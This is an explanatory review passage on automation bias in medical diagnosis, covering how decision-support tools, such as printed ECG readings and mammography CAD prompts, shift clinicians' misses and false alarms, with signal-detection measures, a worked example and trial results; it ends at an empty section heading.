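# Automation bias in medical diagnosis: how decision-support tools and clinicians' training change missed cases and false alarms

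## How a diagnostic aid changes a clinician's misses and false alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than its reliability warrants, which leads people to adopt the machine's errors. In medical diagnosis, the output comes from decision-support tools, which are software that flags, scores or names a possible diagnosis but leaves the decision to a clinician. Examples include software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and a language model that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor from a written case. Software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without any specialist checking the result is not a decision-support tool, because no clinician makes the decision.

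Diagnostic aids often help. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the field and found randomised trials in which AI support raised the detection of breast cancers and of adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. The evidence of harm in the same review is weaker and comes largely from small experiments in which researchers planted errors in the advice. These findings are compatible because a tool can lower the average error rate while raising it for the patients on whom the tool is wrong. Whether the average improves depends partly on how well the clinician diagnoses alone and how they respond to a flag or the lack of one.

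### How the tool enters the work

Older mammography software marks spots on the image for the reader (the clinician who interprets it) to inspect. These marks, called prompts, only show where to look. But Patterson and Kunar (2024) point out in *The message matters* that a bright mark draws the eye whether or not it is right, and can cover tissue the reader needs to see.

Other software shows a risk score, a message such as "cancer present", or a named diagnosis alongside the case. This advice is harder to check than a mark, because a reader can look at a marked spot in a moment, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

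A tool can also give a second opinion after the clinician's own reading, an order that US rules for mammography prompts have required. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared this order with prompts that appear immediately, using untrained volunteers who searched mammograms for implanted cancers. The volunteers missed fewer cancers when they searched first, and they raised no more false alarms. When the prompts were optional, though, the volunteers requested them on only 34% of images. An eye-tracking study that Kunar discusses also found that people covered less of the image before the computer check when they knew one would follow.

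Triage software scores cases before anyone reads them, and its scores determine which cases go to two readers, which go to one, and which are read first. A wrongly low score harms the patient by reducing the human attention the case gets. Some researchers have proposed sending the cases that software clears to less experienced staff. Patterson and Kunar object that if junior readers depend more on the tool, they are the most likely to miss what it failed to flag.

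### Names for the errors

A miss is a diseased patient judged healthy, and a false alarm is a healthy patient judged possibly diseased. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients correctly identified, and specificity is the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. All four terms can describe the tool alone, the clinician alone (unaided performance) or the two together. An unflagged case is a diseased patient for whom the tool raises no correct flag.

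A clinician makes a commission error by acting on wrong output from the tool, and an omission error by failing to act because the tool raised no flag. Some cancers are so faint that a reader would overlook them with or without software, and missing one of these is not an omission error, even if the tool also failed to flag it. To count omission errors, researchers therefore need to know how clinicians do on the same cases without the tool. When a tool names a diagnosis, a single commission error can cause both a false alarm and a miss. If the software labels a blood clot in the lung as pneumonia and the doctor agrees, the doctor has raised a false alarm for pneumonia and missed the clot.

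Over-reliance means following the tool when the clinician's own judgement, or a check, would have been right. Under-reliance, also known as algorithm aversion, means rejecting the tool when it was right. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue against attributing over-reliance to laziness. Suppose a mammogram reader knows from experience that the software overlooks few cancers, and that the clinic can recall only so many women for further tests. The reader then has good reason to want stronger signs before recalling a woman whose film the software hasn't marked. The reader may well miss fewer cancers overall as a result, but will send home some borderline patients who would once have been recalled.

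### Skill and threshold

That reader has changed a threshold, which signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes from skill. Each patient raises some degree of suspicion in the clinician. Diseased patients raise more on average, but the two groups overlap, so the clinician has to pick a level of suspicion above which to say "sick". Lowering that level catches more disease but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the level doesn't make the clinician better at telling sick people from healthy ones, which would require less overlap between the suspicion the two groups raise.

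Two formulas measure these things. Let *H* be the share of diseased patients whom the clinician calls sick, *F* the share of healthy patients whom the clinician calls sick, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means guessing, and the practical maximum is about 4. A positive *c* means reluctance to say "sick", and a negative *c* means readiness to say it.

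Doctors who refer less readily can appear better at telling cases apart, as a study without any software shows. In *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018) gave 216 English family doctors 44 written cases of possible lung cancer, half of which warranted urgent referral under national guidance. The doctors referred 46.4% of the patients who warranted it and correctly held back 77.2% of the others. Their average *d′*, a measure of discrimination, was a modest 0.77. Doctors from practices whose urgent referrals unusually often turned out to be cancer were no better at telling the cases apart, but they referred less readily. Kostopoulou and colleagues conclude that instructions and incentives can move the threshold for referral, but that only better evidence improves discrimination.

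An accurate flag gives the clinician more evidence, so a tool can improve the pair's discrimination. It can also lower the clinician's threshold when a flag appears and raise it when none does. In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, 152 students searched mammograms, a tenth of which contained an implanted cancer, with a computer message beside the image that was right two times in three. They missed more cancers when the message read "absent" or did not appear, and they raised more false alarms when it indicated a cancer. The message had a large effect on the threshold (*c*) and no clear overall effect on discrimination (*d′*). In one version, where the message read "cancer likely" and appeared on only some images, the pattern of misses was reversed, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. They also ran no condition without a tool, so the results cannot show how much either group's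 performance differed from unaided reading.

Thresholds also shift with the rarity of disease. In a laboratory search task that Kunar describes, misses rose from 7% when targets appeared in half of the images to 16% when they appeared in a tenth and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth. This complicates the field's standard experiment, the reader study, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases with known answers, with and without the tool. These sets usually contain far more disease than clinicians see in practice, because otherwise the experiment would take years.

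### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began with pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots with an engine fire to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Alberdi and colleagues credit the phrase "automation bias" to *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), but it had already appeared in the subtitle of the same group's *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996). The 1998 definition covers omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

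*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka from the same research programme, describes an experiment in which an automated monitor improved overall performance but led to more errors on the events it handled wrongly. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, half of the students with the monitor and half without. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six more. Students with the monitor averaged 88.67 correct responses, almost the same as the monitor's own reliability of 88%, while students without it averaged 83.68. But students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the monitor could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

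One early explanation for automation bias was that operators doing several tasks at once left one of them to the machine. This does not fully explain the bias in medicine, since reviewers have found the same errors in single tasks such as reading scans and electrocardiograms. Automation bias also occurs outside diagnosis. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%.

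Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people follow the machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they follow the machine despite looking at it. Both forms require that contrary evidence exist. Skitka's students had gauges that never erred, but a radiologist works from the same ambiguous film as the software. Deferring to the software may be quite reasonable at the time, even if a biopsy later proves it wrong. It is therefore harder in medicine than in a cockpit to attribute any single error to bias, and researchers mostly have to compare error rates across many cases.

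### Where the errors come from

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out the bookkeeping for such comparisons. In words:

- team misses = flagged cases the clinician dismisses + unflagged cases the clinician also misses
- team false alarms = false flags the clinician accepts + unflagged healthy people the clinician recalls anyway

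Written as a probability for a patient who has the disease, the sum for misses is:

P(miss) = P(flag) × P(clinician misses, given a flag) + P(no flag) × P(clinician misses, given no flag)

Both calculations hold regardless of how the clinician thinks. Strigini and colleagues also considered a more hopeful model, in which the tool and the reader search independently and a suspicious feature goes unnoticed only if both overlook it. In that model, prompts can only add to what the reader notices. It assumes that readers search exactly as they would without the software, and that they judge a prompted spot exactly as they would one they had found themselves. Strigini and colleagues saw no guarantee that either assumption holds. The model also needs a correction if the software and people fail on the same cases.

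The gap between a clinician's miss rate without a flag and their miss rate with one measures how much their results depend on the tool. A gap of zero means the results do not depend on the tool at all, and a gap of one means the clinician is right exactly when the tool is. Strigini and colleagues used illustrative numbers to show why this gap matters to engineers. They divided cancers into easy ones (90%), with a gap of 0.04, and difficult ones (10%), with a gap of 0.5. Making the software ten times less likely to fail on the easy cancers reduced the team's miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the difficult ones reduced it to 17.1%. Improving the software cannot bring the team's miss rate below the rate at which clinicians dismiss correct flags.

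The sums also help to sort the evidence. Experiments with planted errors estimate what clinicians do when the tool is wrong, but not how often it is wrong in practice. Trials of whole care pathways count the totals that matter to patients, but usually don't show which term changed. Studies of clinicians after the tool is removed measure unaided performance. This appears in neither sum, because a clinician who sees no flag from a trusted tool may perform differently from one who has no tool.

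### A worked example

In this invented example, 10,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have the disease. The tool flags 85 of those 100, along with 990 of the 9,900 healthy people. Two groups of clinicians use it. Group A acts on 95% of correct flags, finds 60% of the unflagged cases, dismisses 80% of false flags and recalls 2% of the unflagged healthy people. Group B, which has had less unaided practice, acts on 98% of correct flags, finds 20% of the unflagged cases, dismisses 60% of false flags and recalls 0.5% of the unflagged healthy people.

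| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags dismissed (of 85) | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Unflagged cases also missed (of 15) | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| **Misses** | **10.3** | **13.7** |
| False flags accepted (of 990) | 198 | 396 |
| Unflagged healthy people recalled (of 8,910) | 178 | 45 |
| **False alarms** | **376** | **441** |

Misses rise from about 10 in group A to 14 in group B, and false alarms rise from about 376 to 441. The groups differ more in how often their errors match the tool's. The tool failed to flag 6 of the 10 patients group A missed and 12 of the 14 group B missed. Its false flags account for just over half of group A's false alarms and nine tenths of group B's. Group B's errors are therefore nearly the same as the tool's, and group B's sensitivity is 86%, close to the 85% the tool would achieve alone. Skitka's students similarly ended up at the level of their monitor.

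A change of threshold alone cannot explain a rise in both kinds of error, because it reduces one kind while increasing the other. Group B's discrimination (*d′*) is a little lower than group A's among flagged people (2.31 against 2.49) and clearly lower among unflagged people (1.73 against 2.31). The groups differ more in threshold (*c*), which is −0.40 with a flag and 0.90 without one for group A, and −0.90 and 1.71 for group B. Group B is readier to say "sick" when the tool flags someone and much more reluctant when it does not, so its threshold shifts further in the wrong direction when the tool errs.

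Because group B dismisses fewer correct flags, it does not do worse with every tool. With a tool that flagged 93 of the 100 diseased people, the two groups would miss about the same number. With a still better tool, group B would miss fewer, provided that nobody's habits changed. So if a hospital counts only total misses, a steadily improving tool could hide a decline in its clinicians' skill for years, until the tool failed.

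### Three ways training can change

In the example, less unaided practice explained group B's figures. This reduction in practice is one of three changes that people tend to confuse when they talk about clinicians' training and AI.

Clinicians who practise less without the tool risk deskilling, which means losing a skill they once had through relying on a tool. In the calculations, deskilling should appear mainly as more misses among unflagged cases. But group B's 20% may mean either that its clinicians can no longer find those cases or that they still can but have stopped looking hard while the tool is on. Only a test with the tool off can distinguish these explanations, and Sánchez found just one study with direct evidence of this kind, from colonoscopy.

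Teaching clinicians how a tool works and how it fails is the obvious remedy for automation bias, but early results are not encouraging. In a second experiment, Skitka told 144 students, working alone or in pairs, either that they could verify the monitor's instructions, that they must verify them, or that people tend to over-rely on such aids and make omission and commission errors. The briefing made no significant difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Later work with mammograms is more mixed. Patterson and Kunar cite evidence that people search more thoroughly after hearing that a tool is fallible. But *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people told about a tool's drawbacks raised as many false alarms on wrong prompts as people told about its benefits.

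Instruction may also do no more than move clinicians' threshold for accepting a flag. Suppose a course on AI errors made group B warier of flags but did not change its ability to tell correct flags from false ones. If the group then dismissed 80% of false flags, as group A does, it would also dismiss about 7% of correct ones, resulting in 198 fewer false alarms and about four more misses. A course that taught clinicians to recognise which flags are false would help more, but it would have to teach diagnosis as much as AI.

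Students and residents who learn with the tool from the start risk never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because the tool did the work during training. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls this an "inhibition to upskilling" and worries about interns who take a diagnosis from software without examining the patient thoroughly. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and Sánchez still lists the effect of early AI access on trainees' reasoning as an open research question. Never-skilling is also harder to detect than deskilling. A hospital can compare an experienced endoscopist's results with their record from before the software arrived. A resident who has always had the tool has no such record, so the hospital must compare them with residents who learned without it, and those residents will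 become harder to find.

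## Computer readings printed on electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. The standard test records it from twelve angles, called leads, and doctors check the tracing for abnormal rhythms and for changes in shape that suggest a blocked artery or diseased heart muscle. The test is quick and cheap, so emergency departments, wards and family practices all use it, and many of the doctors who read the results are not heart specialists. Akalu, Nigatu and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* that residents (doctors in specialist training) read ECGs more accurately with each year of residency.

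According to GE Healthcare's *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm*, researchers first digitised the ECG signal in the 1950s and soon began developing programs to interpret it. NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) described the computer's reading of heart rhythm as a standard feature of most modern machines, when Americans had about 100 million ECGs a year. The machine prints a proposed diagnosis, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "inferior infarct", on the tracing before any doctor looks at it. Professional recommendations require a physician to check every computer reading, but the doctor who ordered the test may have to start treatment before a cardiologist has checked the reading.

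### Experiments with wrong readings

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, tested how these printed diagnoses affect internal medicine residents. Thirty residents interpreted 23 ECGs, with or without the computer's diagnosis. The computer's wrong diagnoses significantly influenced their readings, according to a later summary by Novotny, Bond and colleagues in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation*.

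Computer readings can also influence treatment. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents a short case and one ECG. For some residents, the ECG carried a wrong computer reading of acute ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle). The wrong reading affected how aggressively residents chose to treat the patient.

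Both experiments tested only residents. Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, used 9,000 ECG readings to compare cardiology fellows (doctors training in that subspecialty) with fellows in other fields, such as cancer medicine. Novotny and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Fifteen fellows from each group, at a hospital in Brno, Czech Republic, read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart. In one round they saw no computer diagnosis. In another they saw a single diagnosis, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong on half of the ECGs, and could confirm it or write their own. In the last round they chose from four diagnoses, one of which was correct.

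On average, the fellows read electrocardiograms more accurately with a single computer diagnosis than with none, even though half of those diagnoses were wrong. Their accuracy rose substantially when the diagnosis was correct and fell when it was wrong. The fall in accuracy in this table comes from Bond and colleagues, and the other figures come from Novotny and colleagues.

| | Cardiology fellows | Other fellows |
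|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct diagnosis | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Agreed with a wrong diagnosis | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Fall in accuracy with a wrong diagnosis | 43.20% | 58.95% |
| Confidence when right, no diagnosis shown (1–10) | 7.95 | 6.96 |
| Confidence when right, correct diagnosis shown | 8.40 | 7.47 |
| Confidence when right, wrong diagnosis shown | 7.76 | 7.05 |

The falls of 43% and 59% probably compare readings made with a wrong computer diagnosis to those made with a correct one, rather than to unaided readings. In a regression by Novotny and colleagues, the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no computer diagnosis as with a wrong one, and 10.87 times as high with a correct one. At those ratios, a fellow who read 40% of ECGs correctly when the computer was wrong would read about 48% correctly with no diagnosis and 88% with a correct one. On these figures, a correct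 diagnosis raised accuracy more than a wrong one lowered it, so a machine that is usually right should raise average accuracy.

When the computer was right, cardiology fellows and other fellows did not detectably differ in accuracy, though the cardiology fellows otherwise did better. When the computer was wrong, the fellows outside cardiology agreed with it more often, but with only fifteen people in each group, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bond and colleagues nevertheless conclude that wrong computer diagnoses affect less expert doctors more. The comparison is also narrow, because the cardiology fellows averaged only 36 months' experience, against 28 for the others.

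The fellows' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Both groups were less sure of their correct readings when the computer disagreed than when it agreed, but the fellows outside cardiology were about as confident when shown a wrong computer diagnosis as when shown none. Bond and colleagues also tried to predict which readings were correct from the fellows' confidence, age, experience and specialty. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. A hospital could not safely rely on junior doctors' doubts to decide which ECGs a cardiologist should see first.

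Both groups did better when given four possible diagnoses than when given none, and Novotny and colleagues suggest that machines should print several. But the four always included the correct diagnosis, which no real machine can guarantee, and both groups always did this round last.

### False alarms in practice

The worst category in the Brno experiment, "dangerously incorrect", covers both overlooking an emergency and diagnosing one that does not exist, so the experiment does not separate misses from false alarms. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) counted false alarms among real patients. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke, so doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

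The researchers reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 of the ECGs (19%), which came from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the doctor who had ordered the ECG did not correct the reading. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, 90 had unnecessary tests, and 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation.

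Doctors caught the computer's error for about three quarters of the patients, but the errors they missed almost always had consequences. Bogun and colleagues studied only ECGs that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, so they could not count patients whose fibrillation it had missed. They also had no comparison group of doctors reading ECGs without the computer, some of whom would have made the same mistakes.

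*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a later study of Swedish primary care, found fewer computer errors than Bogun's study, but doctors left a larger share of them uncorrected. The software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm, atrial flutter, in 89 of 988 patients (9%). Primary care doctors did not correct 36 of those 89 readings (40%), and 12 patients received anticoagulants they did not need. These doctors may have corrected a smaller share because they had less practice with ECGs, but differences in the patients, the software or the records could also explain it.

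There is less evidence about misses. In *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, a Japanese task force warned that patients may go without essential treatment when an automated reading misses a serious abnormality. It also noted that very few studies have examined how often automated readings are wrong in practice. Researchers who collect only ECGs that the computer called abnormal will find few omission errors.

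### Why doctors accept a printed diagnosis

Unlike a prompt on a mammogram, a printed ECG reading gives a diagnosis. A doctor can accept it by leaving the text unchanged, but must find another explanation for the tracing to reject it. Novotny and colleagues attribute the effect partly to anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion) and partly to confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports it). A doctor who has just read "atrial fibrillation" may look for irregular beats and find them in a tracing distorted by electrical interference. Prescribing an anticoagulant because of this false alarm would be a commission error.

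A junior doctor working without a cardiologist is most at risk from a wrong computer reading, because rejecting it requires the skill to make a better one. If the doctor accepts it, treatment may begin before anyone more experienced sees the ECG. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, lists fatigue, a concern on night shifts, alongside training among the factors that affect accuracy. Readings that call for a quick decision are also among the less reliable ones. In *ECG Cases 30 Beware Computer Interpretation Errors*, McLaren warns emergency doctors that the computer becomes less accurate as findings become more clinically important.

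Hospital records support this account only in part. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared computer reports with physicians' final versions for 159,630 ECGs at a Los Angeles hospital. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, but those with over 36 years changed only 28.4%. The researchers counted any change of wording and did not establish whether the physician or the computer was right. The less experienced physicians may have over-relied on the software, or they may have read easier ECGs or used newer versions of the software. The share of reports changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, as the hospital updated the program.

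The physicians in that study removed terms related to ischaemia 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. The software may report heart damage too readily, but physicians may also be better at removing a wrong diagnosis than at noticing a missing one. If so, counts of corrections would understate omission errors.

*Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) reports interviews with 23 clinicians in Britain's National Health Service, most of whom did not trust current systems for interpreting electrocardiograms. Clinicians had been told at various stages of their careers to ignore the printed readings, and some felt uneasy when a reading suggested a disease they could not see. Ignoring every reading would prevent commission errors, but it would also discard the correct diagnoses that let the Brno fellows outside cardiology match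 the cardiology fellows.

### AI readings since 2025

Older ECG programs apply fixed rules to the tracing. Newer AI programs learn from large collections of ECGs, and on some difficult tasks they are now more accurate than the doctors they are meant to help. The SGEM (2026), an emergency medicine podcast, reviewed an experiment with Queen of Hearts, a program that looks for blocked coronary arteries. On deliberately ambiguous ECGs, the program was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for 53 emergency physicians and 65.5% for 42 cardiologists, all working without the program. On ECGs this difficult, asking a cardiologist would have done little to prevent errors, and a doctor who deferred to the program would usually have done better.

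Healthcare in Europe reported a retrospective study of the same program in patients with suspected ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack that usually requires doctors to reopen an artery urgently. From the first ECG, the program identified 553 of 601 confirmed cases, while standard triage identified 427. Its false-positive rate was 7.9%, compared with 41.8% for standard triage. These results are for the program alone, so they do not show whether a doctor using it would have recognised any of the 48 heart attacks it missed.

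In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six cardiologists, ranging from residents to senior doctors, read 403 ECGs for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. They read each ECG first alone and then, at least a month later, with an AI tool's estimated probability and classification. With the AI, average sensitivity rose by 10.9 percentage points and specificity by 5.6, so the cardiologists missed fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms. They could not have improved both just by becoming more or less willing to diagnose the disease.

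Across 2,418 pairs of readings, the cardiologists changed 317 wrong answers to right ones and 100 right answers to wrong ones. The AI may have misled them in some of those 100 cases, but doctors who read the same ECG twice will change some answers even without AI. All six read the ECGs without the AI first, so familiarity with the task could explain part of the gain.

*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026) reports a less favourable balance between missed cases and false alarms in a trial in Busan, South Korea. Doctors saw the AI's output on alternating days, with 761 patients on AI days and 763 on the others. On AI days, detection of STEMI was more sensitive but less specific, and patients received artery-opening treatment sooner. The doctors may have accepted the AI's false alarms, or having the AI may have made them more willing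 to diagnose heart attacks in general.

Computer readings helped on average in these two studies, as they had in older research. Neither study's totals separate out the ECGs that the AI misread, so it remains unclear whether clinicians still follow wrong readings as often as the Brno fellows did, or whether cardiology training still offers any protection. More accurate software could reduce the total harm even if doctors became less critical of it. If a program is wrong on 20% of ECGs and doctors accept 30% of its errors, they adopt a wrong reading on 6% of ECGs. If a better program is wrong on 8% and doctors accept twice the share of its errors, 60%, they adopt a wrong reading on 4.8%.

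Two registered experiments address parts of this question, but neither registration includes results. Bauer (2025), in *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, planned to have about 130 physicians and medical students look for heart attacks on ECGs, first alone and then with AI. The outcomes include false positives, false negatives and how closely participants follow the AI's estimate. The Federal University of Minas Gerais's *Evaluation of Clinical Intelligence Support to Reduce Errors in Normal ECGs (PRECISE-ECG)* will test whether AI changes the number of false alarms specialists raise on normal ECGs.

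## Computer prompts on screening mammograms in a British trial

The R2 ImageChecker, the market leader in mammography software in the early 2000s, scanned a digitised copy of the mammogram film for patterns that might indicate cancer, such as masses and calcifications (small deposits of calcium). It marked each one with a prompt but did not propose a diagnosis.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) cite evaluations in which the program marked around 90% of cancers and placed an average of 2.06 prompts per case. A case consists of four films, two of each breast. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so almost every prompt a reader sees in routine screening is false.

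### The trial

British screening units commonly have two people read each mammogram. The health service funded a trial to find out whether less qualified readers using computer-aided detection, especially radiographers (who take X-rays and can train to read them), could replace a radiologist as the second reader. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) tested 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians from five English centres.

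Each reader judged the same 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had caught 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, which were interval cancers that an expert panel later found on the screening films. The prompts appeared on a paper printout beside the films, and the researchers told readers to study the films first.

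Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between readings with and without prompts. The program did not improve the radiographers' readings either. The 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity was 71% to 81% without prompts and 69% to 79% with them. For radiologists, it was 75% to 81% without prompts and 76% to 81% with them.

The researchers then tried a set of 120 cases that favoured the program. It included 44 cancers, each previously missed by a reader, and the researchers preferred cancers that the program marked. Among 35 readers, average sensitivity rose from 78% to 81% and specificity from 86% to 87%, but neither change was quite statistically significant. Taylor and colleagues suggested that the program raised too many false prompts and did poorly on subtle cancers. They also noted that a prompt cannot help a reader decide whether a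 spot is cancer.

### Gains and losses that cancelled out

Researchers at City University in London obtained the raw data and sorted the decisions by whether the program had been right. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) count a cancer as correctly marked if any prompt fell on it. The program correctly marked 45 of the 60 cancers. On the other 15, it placed no prompts or placed them only in the wrong places.

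| Readers' errors | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Misses: correctly marked cancers | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Misses: cancers the program failed to mark | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| **Misses: all cancers** | **24.7%** | **24.2%** |
| False alarms: healthy women with no prompts | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| False alarms: healthy women with false prompts | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| **False alarms: all healthy women** | **18.3%** | **18.2%** |

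With prompts, readers did slightly better where the program was right and slightly worse where it was wrong. The only change that was statistically significant by itself was the fall in false alarms among healthy women whose mammograms the program left unmarked, although its designers had meant it to help readers find cancers.

Readers gave different answers with and without prompts in 422 of 2,988 pairs of decisions about cancers. The decision with prompts was better in 220 of these pairs and worse in 202. Many of these changes would have happened on any second reading. But the changes were more often for the better when the program correctly marked the cancer (147 better, 113 worse) and more often for the worse when it failed to mark it (73 better, 89 worse). Chance alone would produce a link this strong between the program's marking and the direction of the changes about 3% of the time.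 That figure is probably too low, since the test treats the decisions of 50 readers about the same 60 cancers as if they were unrelated.

If readers had recalled every correctly marked cancer and otherwise kept to their unaided decisions, they would have missed 14.3% of cancers instead of 24.7%. But they dismissed many correct prompts, which they had to pick out from a much larger number of false ones.

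Colleagues working with the City researchers watched readers use the program and asked them to think aloud. The readers had instructions to treat a prompt only as a cue to look, but some used it to decide whether to recall a woman. One reader, examining the mammograms of a woman with dense breasts, said that without the prompt she would probably have let the case go, but that she would now probably recall it. Others treated the absence of a prompt as evidence that a woman was healthy.

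Counting recalls treats a decision as correct even when a reader recalls a woman with cancer because of a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms on which readers had marked the spots that concerned them. In the 45 cases of cancer that at least one reader had missed, about 13.5% of recalls were for the wrong spot, with or without prompts. When using prompts, readers were about two percentage points more likely to judge a cancer suspicious if the program had marked it, and nearly four points less likely if it had not. The opposing effects therefore also appear in readers' judgements of individual spots, which makes it unlikely that readers were simply ignoring the program.

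### A set of cases on which the program mostly failed

The trial included too few cancers without prompts to show precisely how readers respond when the program marks nothing. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, for their 2004 experiment. The program failed on 20 of the cancers, placing prompts only in the wrong places on 11 and no prompts on nine. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged the set with prompts, and the researchers did not warn them that the program would do worse than before.

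These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but the result was so low that they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without prompts. Those readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Correct decisions | 20 readers with prompts | 19 readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with prompts only in the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
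| Cancers with no prompts (9) | 21% | 46% |
| **All cancers (30)** | **52%** | **68%** |
| Healthy women with false prompts (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women with no prompts (18) | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where each one was. From their comments, the researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible on the films. Without those six, sensitivity was 61% with prompts and 73% without. For cancers with no prompts, the figures were 33% and 54%, respectively.

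On cases with no prompts, readers with and without the program seem to have differed mostly in their threshold for recall. Leaving out the six doubtful cancers, the figures give a discrimination (*d′*) of 1.12 for readers with the program and 1.28 for readers without it, a modest gap. The threshold (*c*) was 1.00 with the program and 0.54 without it, so readers who could see that the program had marked nothing were much more reluctant to recall. They therefore missed more cancers but raised half as many false alarms on those cases.

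The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. They could not have, because they designed the second half only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without, so the group with prompts, which did worse, was not less qualified on paper. But it also did nine points worse on correctly marked cancers, where prompts should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it reflects a consistent difference between the groups, it would account for most of the 13-point gap on cancers with misplaced prompts and only about a third of the 25-point gap on cancers with no prompts.

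The readers with prompts had also formed their habits in the original trial, where the prompts were more reliable. Each set of 60 cases in that trial contained one or two cancers with no prompts, and between six and 11 healthy women with none, so a reader could reasonably conclude that a case without prompts was probably healthy. In the new set, a third of the cases without prompts were cancers. Only ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, but five of those ten had found the prompts more useful than before, because fewer were distracting.

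Two other groups found similar effects with different designs. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes both studies. In one, by Zheng and colleagues, seven radiologists read images with prompts of varying quality. Less accurate prompts led them to miss more cancers in areas without prompts. In the other, by Taplin and colleagues, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without software. With the software, they were more likely to identify visible cancers that it marked and less likely to identify those it did not mark. In both studies the same radiologists read under every condition, so differences between groups of readers cannot explain the results.

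### Skilled readers and difficult cancers

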